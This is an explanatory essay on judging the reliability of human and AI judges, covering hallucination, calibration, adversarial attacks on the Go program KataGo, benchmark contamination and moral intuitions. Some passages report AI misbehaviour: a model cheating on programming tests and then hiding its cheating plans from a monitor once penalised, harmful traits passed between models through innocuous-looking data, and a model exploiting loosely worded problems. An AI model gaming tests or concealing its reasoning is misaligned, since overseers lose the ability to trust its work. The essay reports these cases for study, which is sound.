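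Miao and Kearns then repeated some of the training examples, as few as 5 per cent of them, to make the model overconfident about those facts. This reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was clear in six of the eight set-ups. A model can therefore hallucinate less even as its calibration gets worse. The relationship between monofacts, calibration and errors varied a lot between models and datasets. The share of monofacts is therefore a reasonable guide to whether one body of facts will cause more errors than another, but an observer could not use it to calculate a new model's error rate.

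The theory began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of that paper's mathematical result guarantees nothing once the training text is very large compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala removed this restriction by adding an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

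That early theory also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. On this account, a model that proposes plausible new hypotheses will produce both discoveries and falsehoods. It will make one discovery for every falsehood if half of its hypotheses are true, and one for every nine falsehoods if a tenth are true.

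Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and DNA changes with particular effects, then checked the proposals against results that became available after the training data ended. Models whose training data contained more monofacts (facts that appear only once) consistently made more correct discoveries. This complicates using monofacts as a warning sign of hallucination, because a developer who repeats facts to reduce hallucination may also make the model worse at suggesting anything new. Whether that matters depends on whether people want the model to look up birthdays or to find materials.

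Outsiders usually cannot count the monofacts because developers don't publish the training data, but they can still roughly predict which facts a model will get wrong. A model is more likely to be wrong about a local councillor's birthday than a president's, and about the year an obscure book came out than the language it was written in.

### When guessing pays

Missing facts explain why a model may not know an answer, but not why it gives one anyway. Kalai and colleagues think the way tests are usually scored encourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance and may score higher.

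Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, model A answers "I don't know", while model B guesses and gets 6 right. Model B scores 76 to model A's 70, despite giving 24 false answers. A developer who chooses models by score will keep model B. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

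They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t, and taking off t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this expected score is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes it best to answer exactly when confidence is above the threshold.

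| Threshold, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the guesser in the example would lose 24 points and score 52, while the honest model would still score 70. Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for the same reason.

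The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much hallucination the scoring causes. A test score affects a model's behaviour only if developers train the model to raise it or use it to choose between models. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can judge its own confidence reasonably well, because the model will still answer when it is wrong but sure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* adds that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating the two in an experiment. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with different penalties, then compare their responses to questions whose answers none of them could know.

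An observer can still apply the rule before any such test. If training didn't penalize a system for wrong answers, the fact that it gives an answer is poor evidence that it has any basis for that answer.

### Storms missing from the training data

Language models learn from so much text that it's hard to say exactly what their training data leaves out. Weather models learn from a fixed record of past weather, so researchers can remove one kind of event and test what difference that makes. This lets them study distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it now encounters.

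In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues trained four versions of FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast the weather from past observations. They trained one on the full record and another on a record without any tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. For the other two, they removed these storms from only one region, the North Atlantic for one version and the western Pacific for the other. Sun's team then tested all four versions on category 5 cyclones.

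The version trained without strong cyclones from any region could not extend what it learned from weaker storms to forecast the category 5 storms accurately. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one region showed some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. Having storms of that strength in the training data mattered more than having them from the same region.

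All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather as a whole, so overall accuracy gave no reason to prefer one to another, even though one was useless for the most dangerous storms. An observer could have anticipated that failure from the list of training cases, but the list was a less precise guide to how far the learning would extend. It could reasonably have led an observer to expect that a model trained without strong Atlantic storms would fail in the Atlantic.

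This matters to forecasters because the worst future storm may be stronger than any on record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use the term "gray swans" for extreme events that are plausible but have never been observed. They made small changes to the weather conditions before Hurricane Fiona of 2022, so that a computer model produced a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a much lower central pressure, a sign of a more intense storm. Such simulated storms could fill gaps in training data, but they would help only as far as the computer model can realistically simulate storms that nobody has seen.

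Ordinary AI weather models are trained on data that includes past strong storms, and they forecast cyclones better than the experiment alone might suggest. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) found that forecasters could use AI predictions of a cyclone's path directly but needed to correct predictions of its intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading conventional forecasting system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than across the world as a whole. These results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings, because a model can do well on the sorts of cyclones it has learned from and still fail on a storm stronger than all of them.

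### Go programs that lose to strange play

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and each other's stones. It seems ideal for learning because the rules never change, each game has a clear winner, and a program can play an enormous number of games against itself. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly from self-play and plays far better than any human. Its training history meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, valid cues and long practice with clear feedback, better than any nurse's or firefighter's does.

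*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs can beat this program, but it steers the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a large closed loop, and KataGo often doesn't protect them until it is too late. This happened even when KataGo could examine up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

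KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers retrained one of their attacking programs against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attacker and another one to the training. The researchers then trained a new attacker that used a larger and more oblong loop. It won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

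The new attacker won less often than the original had against KataGo without the extra training, so the repairs probably made attacks harder. By May 2024 they had not removed the weakness, although a person can easily handle all of these positions. These tests do not show whether later versions still have it.

### Was the training history misleading or misread?

One explanation is that people misread a system's training history. The Go program KataGo trained on a vast number of games, but nearly all of them were against itself. When both players have the same habits, a strategy that neither would choose hardly ever comes up, so the program never suffers the losses that would correct its response. A personnel manager who hires only high scorers has a similar problem, because he never sees how the low scorers would have performed. KataGo's history was good evidence that it would beat players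 who try to play well, which it does, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking for a flaw.

The opponent makes such a difference because he can choose the cases. Suppose a program misjudges only one in a billion of the positions that come up in ordinary play, and a game contains 250 positions. An ordinary opponent would meet a misjudged position about once in four million games, but an opponent who knows how to reach one might do so in most games. The program's average accuracy in ordinary play would be the same in both situations, but it would predict how often the program errs only against the ordinary opponent.

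An observer could have predicted part of this. KataGo learned from games against itself, so it had little practice against strange strategies, and people had already documented some failures of Go programs. But nothing in the training history suggested that loops of stones would be a particular weakness. An observer thinking of human players would probably have expected KataGo to handle them, because amateurs do so easily. McCoy and colleagues warn against judging machines by what people find easy, since a system with a different history may have different weaknesses.

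Misreading does not fully explain KataGo's losses, because the repairs failed. The extra training added loops to KataGo's history, yet it still lost to loops of a new shape. FourCastNet could apply some of what it had learned in one ocean to storms in another, but KataGo did not learn a rule that covered all loops. Its network design or training method may make that rule hard to learn, in which case more examples would help slowly or not at all. The developers may also have used too few examples.

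An observer could not have used a list or count of training cases to predict which of these systems would generalise. Finding out required testing FourCastNet on real storms of a kind missing from its training, and training new opponents to look for positions that KataGo still misjudged.

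## Training history compared with confidence, explanations and track record

When training history doesn't settle whether to believe a judge, an observer may also have the judge's test results, stated confidence and reasons. Each kind of evidence requires something different of the observer and misses different errors.

| Evidence | What the observer needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
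| Training history | Details of the cases, feedback and selection, and some knowledge of the field | Reasons to expect errors before any test, including on new kinds of case | How much this judge actually learned, and weaknesses nobody thought of |
| Confidence | The judge's own estimate, and past results to interpret it | Which of the judge's answers are shakiest | Errors that seem just as certain as right answers |
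| Content | Enough knowledge to check the answer or the argument | Mistakes in this particular case | Errors in steps the observer has to take on trust |
| Track record | Similar cases with independently established answers | How often the judge is right, whatever the reason | Cases unlike the tested ones, and answers the judge had already seen |

### Confidence and coherence

Confidence is the easiest evidence to get, since the observer only has to ask. But Kahneman and Klein warned that it may reflect only how coherent the information is. For example, Amos Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1974 that people predict a student's final grade average more confidently from a first-year record of straight Bs than from a mixture of As and Cs.

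Consistent information can even be worse, because cues often agree when they repeat each other. Suppose two cues each have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance. If the cues are uncorrelated with each other, their best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.57 with performance. If they have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the best sum reaches only 0.41, barely better than one cue alone. Yet an interviewer using the second pair will feel more confident, because those cues nearly always agree.

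Extra information can also raise judges' confidence without improving their accuracy much when nobody tells them their results. In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a man's case history in four instalments. He asked them the same multiple-choice questions about the man after each instalment, without telling them how they had done. Their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, but their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent. The study doesn't show whether their confidence rose because the story became more coherent or because it became longer.

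### Language models before and after post-training

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or a number it states when asked. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap in each group between confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging those gaps. By this measure, the overconfident Dr Adams has a calibration error of 20 points.

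In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated when it had only learned to predict text, but much less so after post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six newer models on a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
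|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

The models answered more accurately, but their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. Most of the increase in calibration error came from post-training itself, and formatting the questions as a chat added about 3 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the post-trained models the same answer either as their own or as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence, although the apparent source of an answer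 has no bearing on whether it is right.

A small calculation shows why the two kinds of training might have different effects. Suppose that for a certain class of questions, the answer that looks best to a model is right 60 per cent of the time and the only alternative is right 40 per cent of the time. Text prediction penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. A model that puts 70 per cent on the better answer has an average penalty of 0.696, and would reduce it to 0.673 by lowering that figure to 60 per cent. Now suppose developers instead give one point for each right answer. A model that gives the better answer with probability p earns an average of

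0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest when p is 1, so the model should always give the same answer. It will then look completely certain but be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels, such as from 70 to 60 per cent, would reduce its prediction penalty. They conjectured that ordinary text prediction removes most opportunities for such improvement, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. To test this, they asked each model every question 50 times and used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as its confidence. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the models trained only to predict text, including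 small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were not.

The theory also predicts that models will be poorly calibrated when they reason before answering, because they often can't foresee where the reasoning will lead. On school mathematics problems, models trained only on text became underconfident when they reasoned. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of their 50 attempts produced a different one. So a history of reward training is a reason to suspect overconfidence, but the way someone asks the question matters too.

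Researchers disagree about which parts of post-training impair calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that imitating example answers left it much better calibrated than preference training did. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that every kind of post-training they examined in another model, Olmo2, impaired calibration. They measured confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer, which may explain some of the difference between the findings.

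Tan and colleagues also had the original text-predicting version of a model estimate how probable the post-trained version's answers were. For one Llama model, this reduced the calibration error on trivia questions from 17 to 3 points. On another set of questions, the error fell only from 45 to 25 points.

### What the newest models' confidence is worth

Companies rarely release the text-predicting versions of their strongest models, so outsiders usually can't compare a model before and after post-training. They can still ask the finished models how sure they are, and the answers vary widely.

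ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, were practically impossible to answer without having been there. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest from Google in the study.

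A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, almost as good as the best models, despite getting only 70.5 per cent of the answers right, compared with 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The volunteer evidently had a better idea of which answers were doubtful. A result from only one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

Three later studies cover harder or less familiar tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined AI agents answering questions. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested models on identifying who had written a text. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of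 success.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 98% | About 82% |
| Identifying an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% |
| Identifying an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% |
| Identifying an author | Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% |
| Identifying an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Solving open problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

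Someone who knew only that all these models had been post-trained would not have predicted such different results on the same authorship task. A model's training history is a reason to measure its calibration directly rather than infer it from that history.

The open problems are an extreme case partly because of how the model selected them. If it overrates some problems and underrates others, the problems it rated highly will include many that it overrated. Khaitan and colleagues also say that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as a full proof. This looks like the human habit of trusting a coherent story, although the cause may be different.

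The model's confidence was still useful for choosing between problems. Khaitan and colleagues removed the problems that had already been solved or were badly stated, and the model solved 9 of the remaining 87. It solved 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75 per cent or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited budget would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems, even though the model solved far fewer of them than its ratings implied.

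An observer can use a track record to turn such ratings into usable probabilities. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time when it gives a confidence rating of 90 per cent, the observer can read that rating as 20 per cent. *BAS* (2026) reports that fitting such a conversion to a fairly small set of questions with known answers reduced calibration errors from between 60 and 90 points to low single figures. The conversion holds only while new questions resemble those used to fit it. If a model rates every answer at 90 per cent, its converted ratings will be calibrated, like Dr Brown's, but they won't help the observer find its mistakes.

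### A layperson facing two experts

When two experts disagree, both may be confident, and a layperson knows too little to settle the question herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how she can still have good reason to believe one rather than the other. This is the same Alvin Goldman who proposed process reliabilism. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's;
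- how many other experts agree with each side;
- what people qualified to assess the experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded;
- any interests or biases that might affect either expert's answer;
- each expert's track record.

A layperson comparing two experts may not be able to judge their arguments directly, because the arguments rely on claims that only specialists can assess. Goldman suggests that she can sometimes use the arguments as indirect evidence. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But it may only show that the first is quicker or more practised at debate.

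The number of experts on each side is also easy to misread. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Additional followers add no evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Another person's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that he would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Similarly, five language models that learned from much the same text may repeat the same mistake, so their agreement may be little better evidence than one model's answer.

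Credentials are the closest item on Goldman's list to training history, which is not listed separately. A credential normally certifies that someone completed training and passed tests, but its value depends on what the training and tests were, which a layperson may not know. Incentives are also partly a matter of history, as with the financial adviser whose clients rewarded confidence.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can often recognise a specialist's past successes without being specialists themselves, because many claims become easier to check with time. For example, anyone in the right place can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly, even though few people could have calculated when it would occur.

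The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers a very similar list of questions about experts' arguments, credibility, numbers, interests and track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains why philosophers have mostly looked for evidence about the experts rather than advising laypeople to work out the answer themselves. Experts' training gives them a large advantage, and a layperson would probably do it badly.

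### Checking an answer without being able to find it

Like the customer with the wardrobe, a layperson can sometimes check an answer that she couldn't have produced. The answer has to come with a test that she can carry out and that covers what she wants to know. Warm radiators, for example, show that a boiler is heating the house, but not whether it is leaking carbon monoxide.

Computer-checked mathematics is a more exact example. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's solutions came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program verifies every step. Someone who trusts that program can accept that a proof is valid without following any of it or considering the model's confidence or training.

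But a valid proof may answer a different question from the one people meant to ask. In two cases, the wording left out conditions and the model exploited the omission. One question allowed a number to be zero, so that an equation imposed no real restriction. Khaitan and colleagues did not count these as solutions, although the proofs were correct. Some of the harder proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain, so they show only that the conclusion follows if those facts are true.

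The researchers therefore also had to check that the proofs were of the intended statements. One language model translated each formal statement back into English, and another compared the translation with the original. On an earlier draft, this check exposed a missing assumption that would have made part of one result empty. All 13 final files passed the check, apparently including those for the two faulty questions. With Lean, the expert only had to read a few statements carefully instead of following about 13,000 lines of proof, but someone still had to know what the questions were supposed to mean.

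### Explanations shaped by reward

If a reader can check every step of an explanation, it doesn't matter how the judge learned to write it. But most explanations contain steps that the reader accepts because they sound right, and for those steps the judge's training matters a great deal.

A convincing explanation is some evidence that a judge's answer is right, because wrong answers are usually harder to support. This evidence is weaker if the judge was rewarded for sounding convincing, as happened when preference training made one model more convincing but no more accurate.

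Such reward can also make an explanation less faithful to how the judge reached the answer. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalised the model for revealing these plans in its reasoning, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning them. An observer who knew about the penalty would have known that reasoning with no mention of cheating was weak evidence of honest work. In September 2026, OpenAI described a practice of hiding models' reasoning from its automated graders, which removes one way for training to reward reasoning that merely looks good.

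### Subliminal learning

Inspecting content can fail even when nobody has tried to make it look good. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the simplest experiment, researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a second model on the rest. This training raised how often the second model named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12 per cent of the time to about 60 per cent. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

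The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had learned to behave harmfully after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of innocent questions, compared with 1 per cent or less for the control models.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different original models. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the first model its trait, and let J describe how a small change in parameters alters the outputs on the lists of numbers. The first model's outputs then differ from the original's by about JΔ. If the second model starts from the original parameters and takes a small step towards reproducing these outputs, using squared error, the step is proportional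 to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the first model's change is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the second model's parameters against Δ, and usually moves them partly along it. The lists don't have to mention owls, because Δ slightly affects many kinds of output. If the second model starts with different parameters, its outputs respond differently to each change, so there is no reason to expect the overlap.

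Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by inspecting the data. Language models asked to detect it failed, and a model shown the numbers in its prompt did not pick up the preference. Someone deciding whether data is safe to train on therefore needs to know what it contains, which model produced it and how developers trained that model.

Subliminal learning affects models that train on the data, not people who read it, so it gives readers no reason to distrust an argument they have checked. The effect may be fragile, since Simon Schrodi and colleagues found later in 2025 that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. They also found that most of the effect depended on the few places where models with different preferences would have written different things.

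### How a training history can void a test

A test on cases with known answers detects errors even when nobody would have found their causes in the training history. As the example with two judges showed, once the test record is long enough, training history barely changes the estimate of a judge's reliability on similar cases. But the observer still needs some of that history to know whether the test was fair.

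SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software faults, and developers long treated it as a leading measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said its audit had found that leading models had been trained on some of the 500 problems. A model can solve such a problem by reproducing the published repair, which is little evidence of how well it would repair a new fault.

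Suppose a model has seen 100 of the 500 problems. It solves 95 of those and 240 of the other 400, so it scores 67 per cent, but a user with new faults should expect it to solve about 60 per cent of them. Another model has seen none of the problems and solves 63 per cent. A user who chose by score would pick the first model, although the second would probably solve more of the new faults.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Because familiar problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, subtracting a few points from every model's score would not correct the results. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well.

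Testers can keep questions private, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did, or use problems that arose after training ended. Supposedly unsolved problems also need checking. Of the 100 problems in Khaitan and colleagues' study, 8 already had solutions when the model gave its estimates, and the model's list wrongly described 5 of these as open.

Another method is to construct new cases so that the right answer is known. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this for an AI judge, a language model that assesses other models' answers. KC damaged good answers, for example by cutting off the end or shuffling the sentences, then asked the judge which version was better. The judge, a small Qwen model, was right 82 per cent of the time in English and 66 per cent in Swahili. KC also swapped the order of the two versions, and in Swahili the judge gave the same verdict both times for only 48 per cent of the pairs.

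Models usually have much less Swahili text to learn from, so an observer might have predicted the weakness in Swahili but not its size. The test used only ten original answers per language, so even the measured size is uncertain. One kind of damage involved removing capitalised words, which may not always have worked in Hindi and Arabic because their scripts have no capital letters.

### Predicting an AI judge's errors case by case

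An overall success rate doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. The parents of the child with the mole faced this problem when they had to decide which of the dermatologist's past cases to count. With enough past verdicts, a computer can learn which features of a case are associated with errors.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten language models rate summaries and answers to questions. They compared these ratings with those of human experts, then trained a separate program for each model and task to predict when the model's rating would be close to the experts'. The programs used features such as the text's length, reading difficulty and topic. For each new text, the system picks the models most likely to agree with an expert and averages their ratings, weighting each model in proportion to its predicted reliability. For example, three models with predicted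 reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 get weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

The resulting ratings matched the experts' more closely than those of any single model or fixed panel in the comparison. But Li and colleagues drew their training and test cases from the same collections, so the results don't show how well the predictions work on unfamiliar material. The programs predict agreement with human ratings, so they would also learn any mistakes the experts regularly made.

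In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) score a language model's verdicts using the model's internal state instead of the text. This state is a long list of numbers, taken just before the model gives its verdict. They take past verdicts that people have checked and subtract the average state for wrong verdicts from the average state for right ones. A new verdict scores higher the more closely its internal state points in the direction of that difference.

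They make this comparison separately for each possible verdict. Suppose a judge is usually right when it prefers answer A and usually wrong when it prefers answer B. A comparison that mixed the verdicts might only detect a preference for A, which would not help find the cases where A was the wrong choice.

In tests with two judges on two tasks, this score distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones better than the judges' stated confidence or the probabilities they assigned to their verdicts. But the method needs a supply of verified verdicts and access to the model's internal state, which companies seldom give outsiders. Xu and colleagues also have to use past results to convert the score into a probability of being right, and update the method periodically as further training changes the judge.

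### When the evidence conflicts

If someone can check the answer itself with reasonable effort, the observer should rely on that check. If not, the best starting point is the judge's track record on similar cases, since it measures reliability directly. The observer needs good reason to believe that people other than the judge established the right answers and that the judge hadn't seen them before judging.

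Training history should then determine how far to rely on that record. *Evaluating expertise* similarly distinguishes an expert's past accuracy from the properties that make the expert accurate. Those properties can be used when there is no record, and they help to estimate how far the expertise extends. A specific defect in training that affects the present case, such as practice on the wrong kind of patient, can justify setting a good record aside, but a merely unimpressive history can't, because a judge with a long and fair record of success on these cases has evidently learned somehow. An excellent training history is also not a reason to trust a judge who keeps failing the same sort of case.

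Confidence is useful mainly for ranking one judge's answers against each other. It works as a probability only after someone has compared it with past results. An explanation supports an answer only as far as the observer has checked it, and a step that turns out to be false adds no support. The same training may have produced both high confidence and a fluent explanation, so the observer shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

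Nobody appears to have tested whether people who follow this rule make better decisions, but it does lead to definite advice. Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks a language model whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The model's answer is no, with 97 per cent confidence and a clear explanation. It was right about 184 of 200 recent leases it could not have seen in training, but all of them were from England, where the law is different. An adviser with no legal qualifications says yes in a single sentence, and has been right about 95 of 100 Scottish deposits. The tenant should lean towards the adviser. If the model's explanation relies on a clause in her lease, she can check whether the clause is there. If it is, she should ask the adviser why it doesn't apply.

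## Moral and philosophical intuitions that get little feedback

People have strong intuitions about questions such as whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and philosophers use these intuitions as evidence for and against theories. Nothing can settle such questions the way a tribunal can settle a tenant's dispute over her deposit. If nothing ever corrects the intuitions, they may be no more reliable than the predictions of an expert who never hears what happened.

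### The No Cognitive Miracles Principle

The psychologist Joshua Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, argues that people should distrust some of their moral intuitions for roughly this reason. His argument has three steps:

1. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them. The experience may be our biological ancestors' (a genetic tendency to fear snakes), our culture's (a fear of guns in someone no gun has ever hurt) or our own (a child's fear of a stove that once burned her).
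2. Some moral problems are unfamiliar, meaning that we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of them. Greene's candidates include climate change, global terrorism and questions in bioethics.
3. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if our automatic responses to these problems were reliably good, so we should rely on them less and on conscious reasoning more.

Greene calls this the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. It resembles Kahneman and Klein's rule, but it also counts the experience of ancestors and culture as training. Some evidence suggests that moral responses do not start from nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a 2007 study in which infants too young to speak watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push him down. When offered both puppets, the infants preferred the helper.

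Greene also uses the principle in a dispute between moral theories. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by pulling a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. People in many cultures judge pushing to be worse, although very few can give a coherent justification for the difference. Consequentialists, who hold that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences, must approve of pushing if it leads to the best outcome. Deontologists believe in duties and rights that can forbid such an act.

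Greene suspects that the footbridge case is unfamiliar. He also thinks that typical deontological judgements come from emotion and typical consequentialist ones from conscious reasoning, so the principle favours consequentialism for unfamiliar problems. The evidence that these judgements come from different processes is largely from brain imaging, and Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, finds it too unclear. One brain region, the inferior parietal lobe, appears on Greene's lists for both emotion and reasoning. But someone can reject Greene's claim about these processes and still accept the principle.

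### What the experience has to be like

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) refines the first premise, arguing that a good intuition requires both good data and a good trainer. Good data are a sufficiently representative set of cases, and a good trainer gives feedback that matches the values of the people who will rely on the intuition. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be prepared to fish in the Mediterranean but not through the ice in Manitoba, and must also learn which fish are worth catching.

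An experiment with rats shows how a learned response can outlast its purpose. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it wants no more, and return it to the lever. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing. It has learned to value pressing the lever without connecting it to a result, a process psychologists call model-free learning. A rat that had learned what the lever does (model-based learning) could stop once it no longer wanted food.

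Greene thinks the aversion to pushing the man works like the first rat's habit. Violence nearly always has bad consequences, so people learn to recoil from it. They still recoil when a philosopher stipulates that pushing the man will have the best possible consequences.

This may be good psychology, but it discredits the intuition only if the intuition was supposed to track consequences. A deontologist can say that people rightly learned to recoil from violence because it wrongs the victim, and that pushing the man wrongs him in the usual way. On that view, the footbridge case is well within the range of cases people learned from. So whether it is unfamiliar in the relevant sense depends on which features of an act matter morally, which is the question the intuition was meant to help answer.

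Responses can also work in situations very different from those that shaped them. In his lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill gives the example of cartoons. Humans presumably saw few moving drawings during their evolution, but people seeing their first cartoon can easily follow what its objects do. The processes they use to follow real objects rely on simple principles that also apply to drawings. These principles are a false theory of physics that trades some accuracy for speed, but they are good enough for cartoons.

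### Can anyone tell which problems are unfamiliar?

Butterfill's main objection is to the second premise. Greene defines an unfamiliar problem as one for which our experience is inadequate, but how much experience is adequate depends on how the automatic process works. Butterfill argues that we don't know enough about how these processes work in ethics to say which problems are unfamiliar. Chess experts, for example, rely on fast processes to win matches, even though winning at chess might look like an unfamiliar problem because it played no part in human evolution.

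It is hard to tell whether the footbridge case is unfamiliar. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, another set of Butterfill's notes, points out that most people have experience of betrayal, of being used for someone else's purposes and of choices with no good option. If the automatic process responds to these components, the case may be familiar. To show that it is, someone would have to identify all the important components and show that combining them adds nothing new. A case that looks ordinary may also be unfamiliar, because fast processes in other areas make characteristic errors that experience does not remove.

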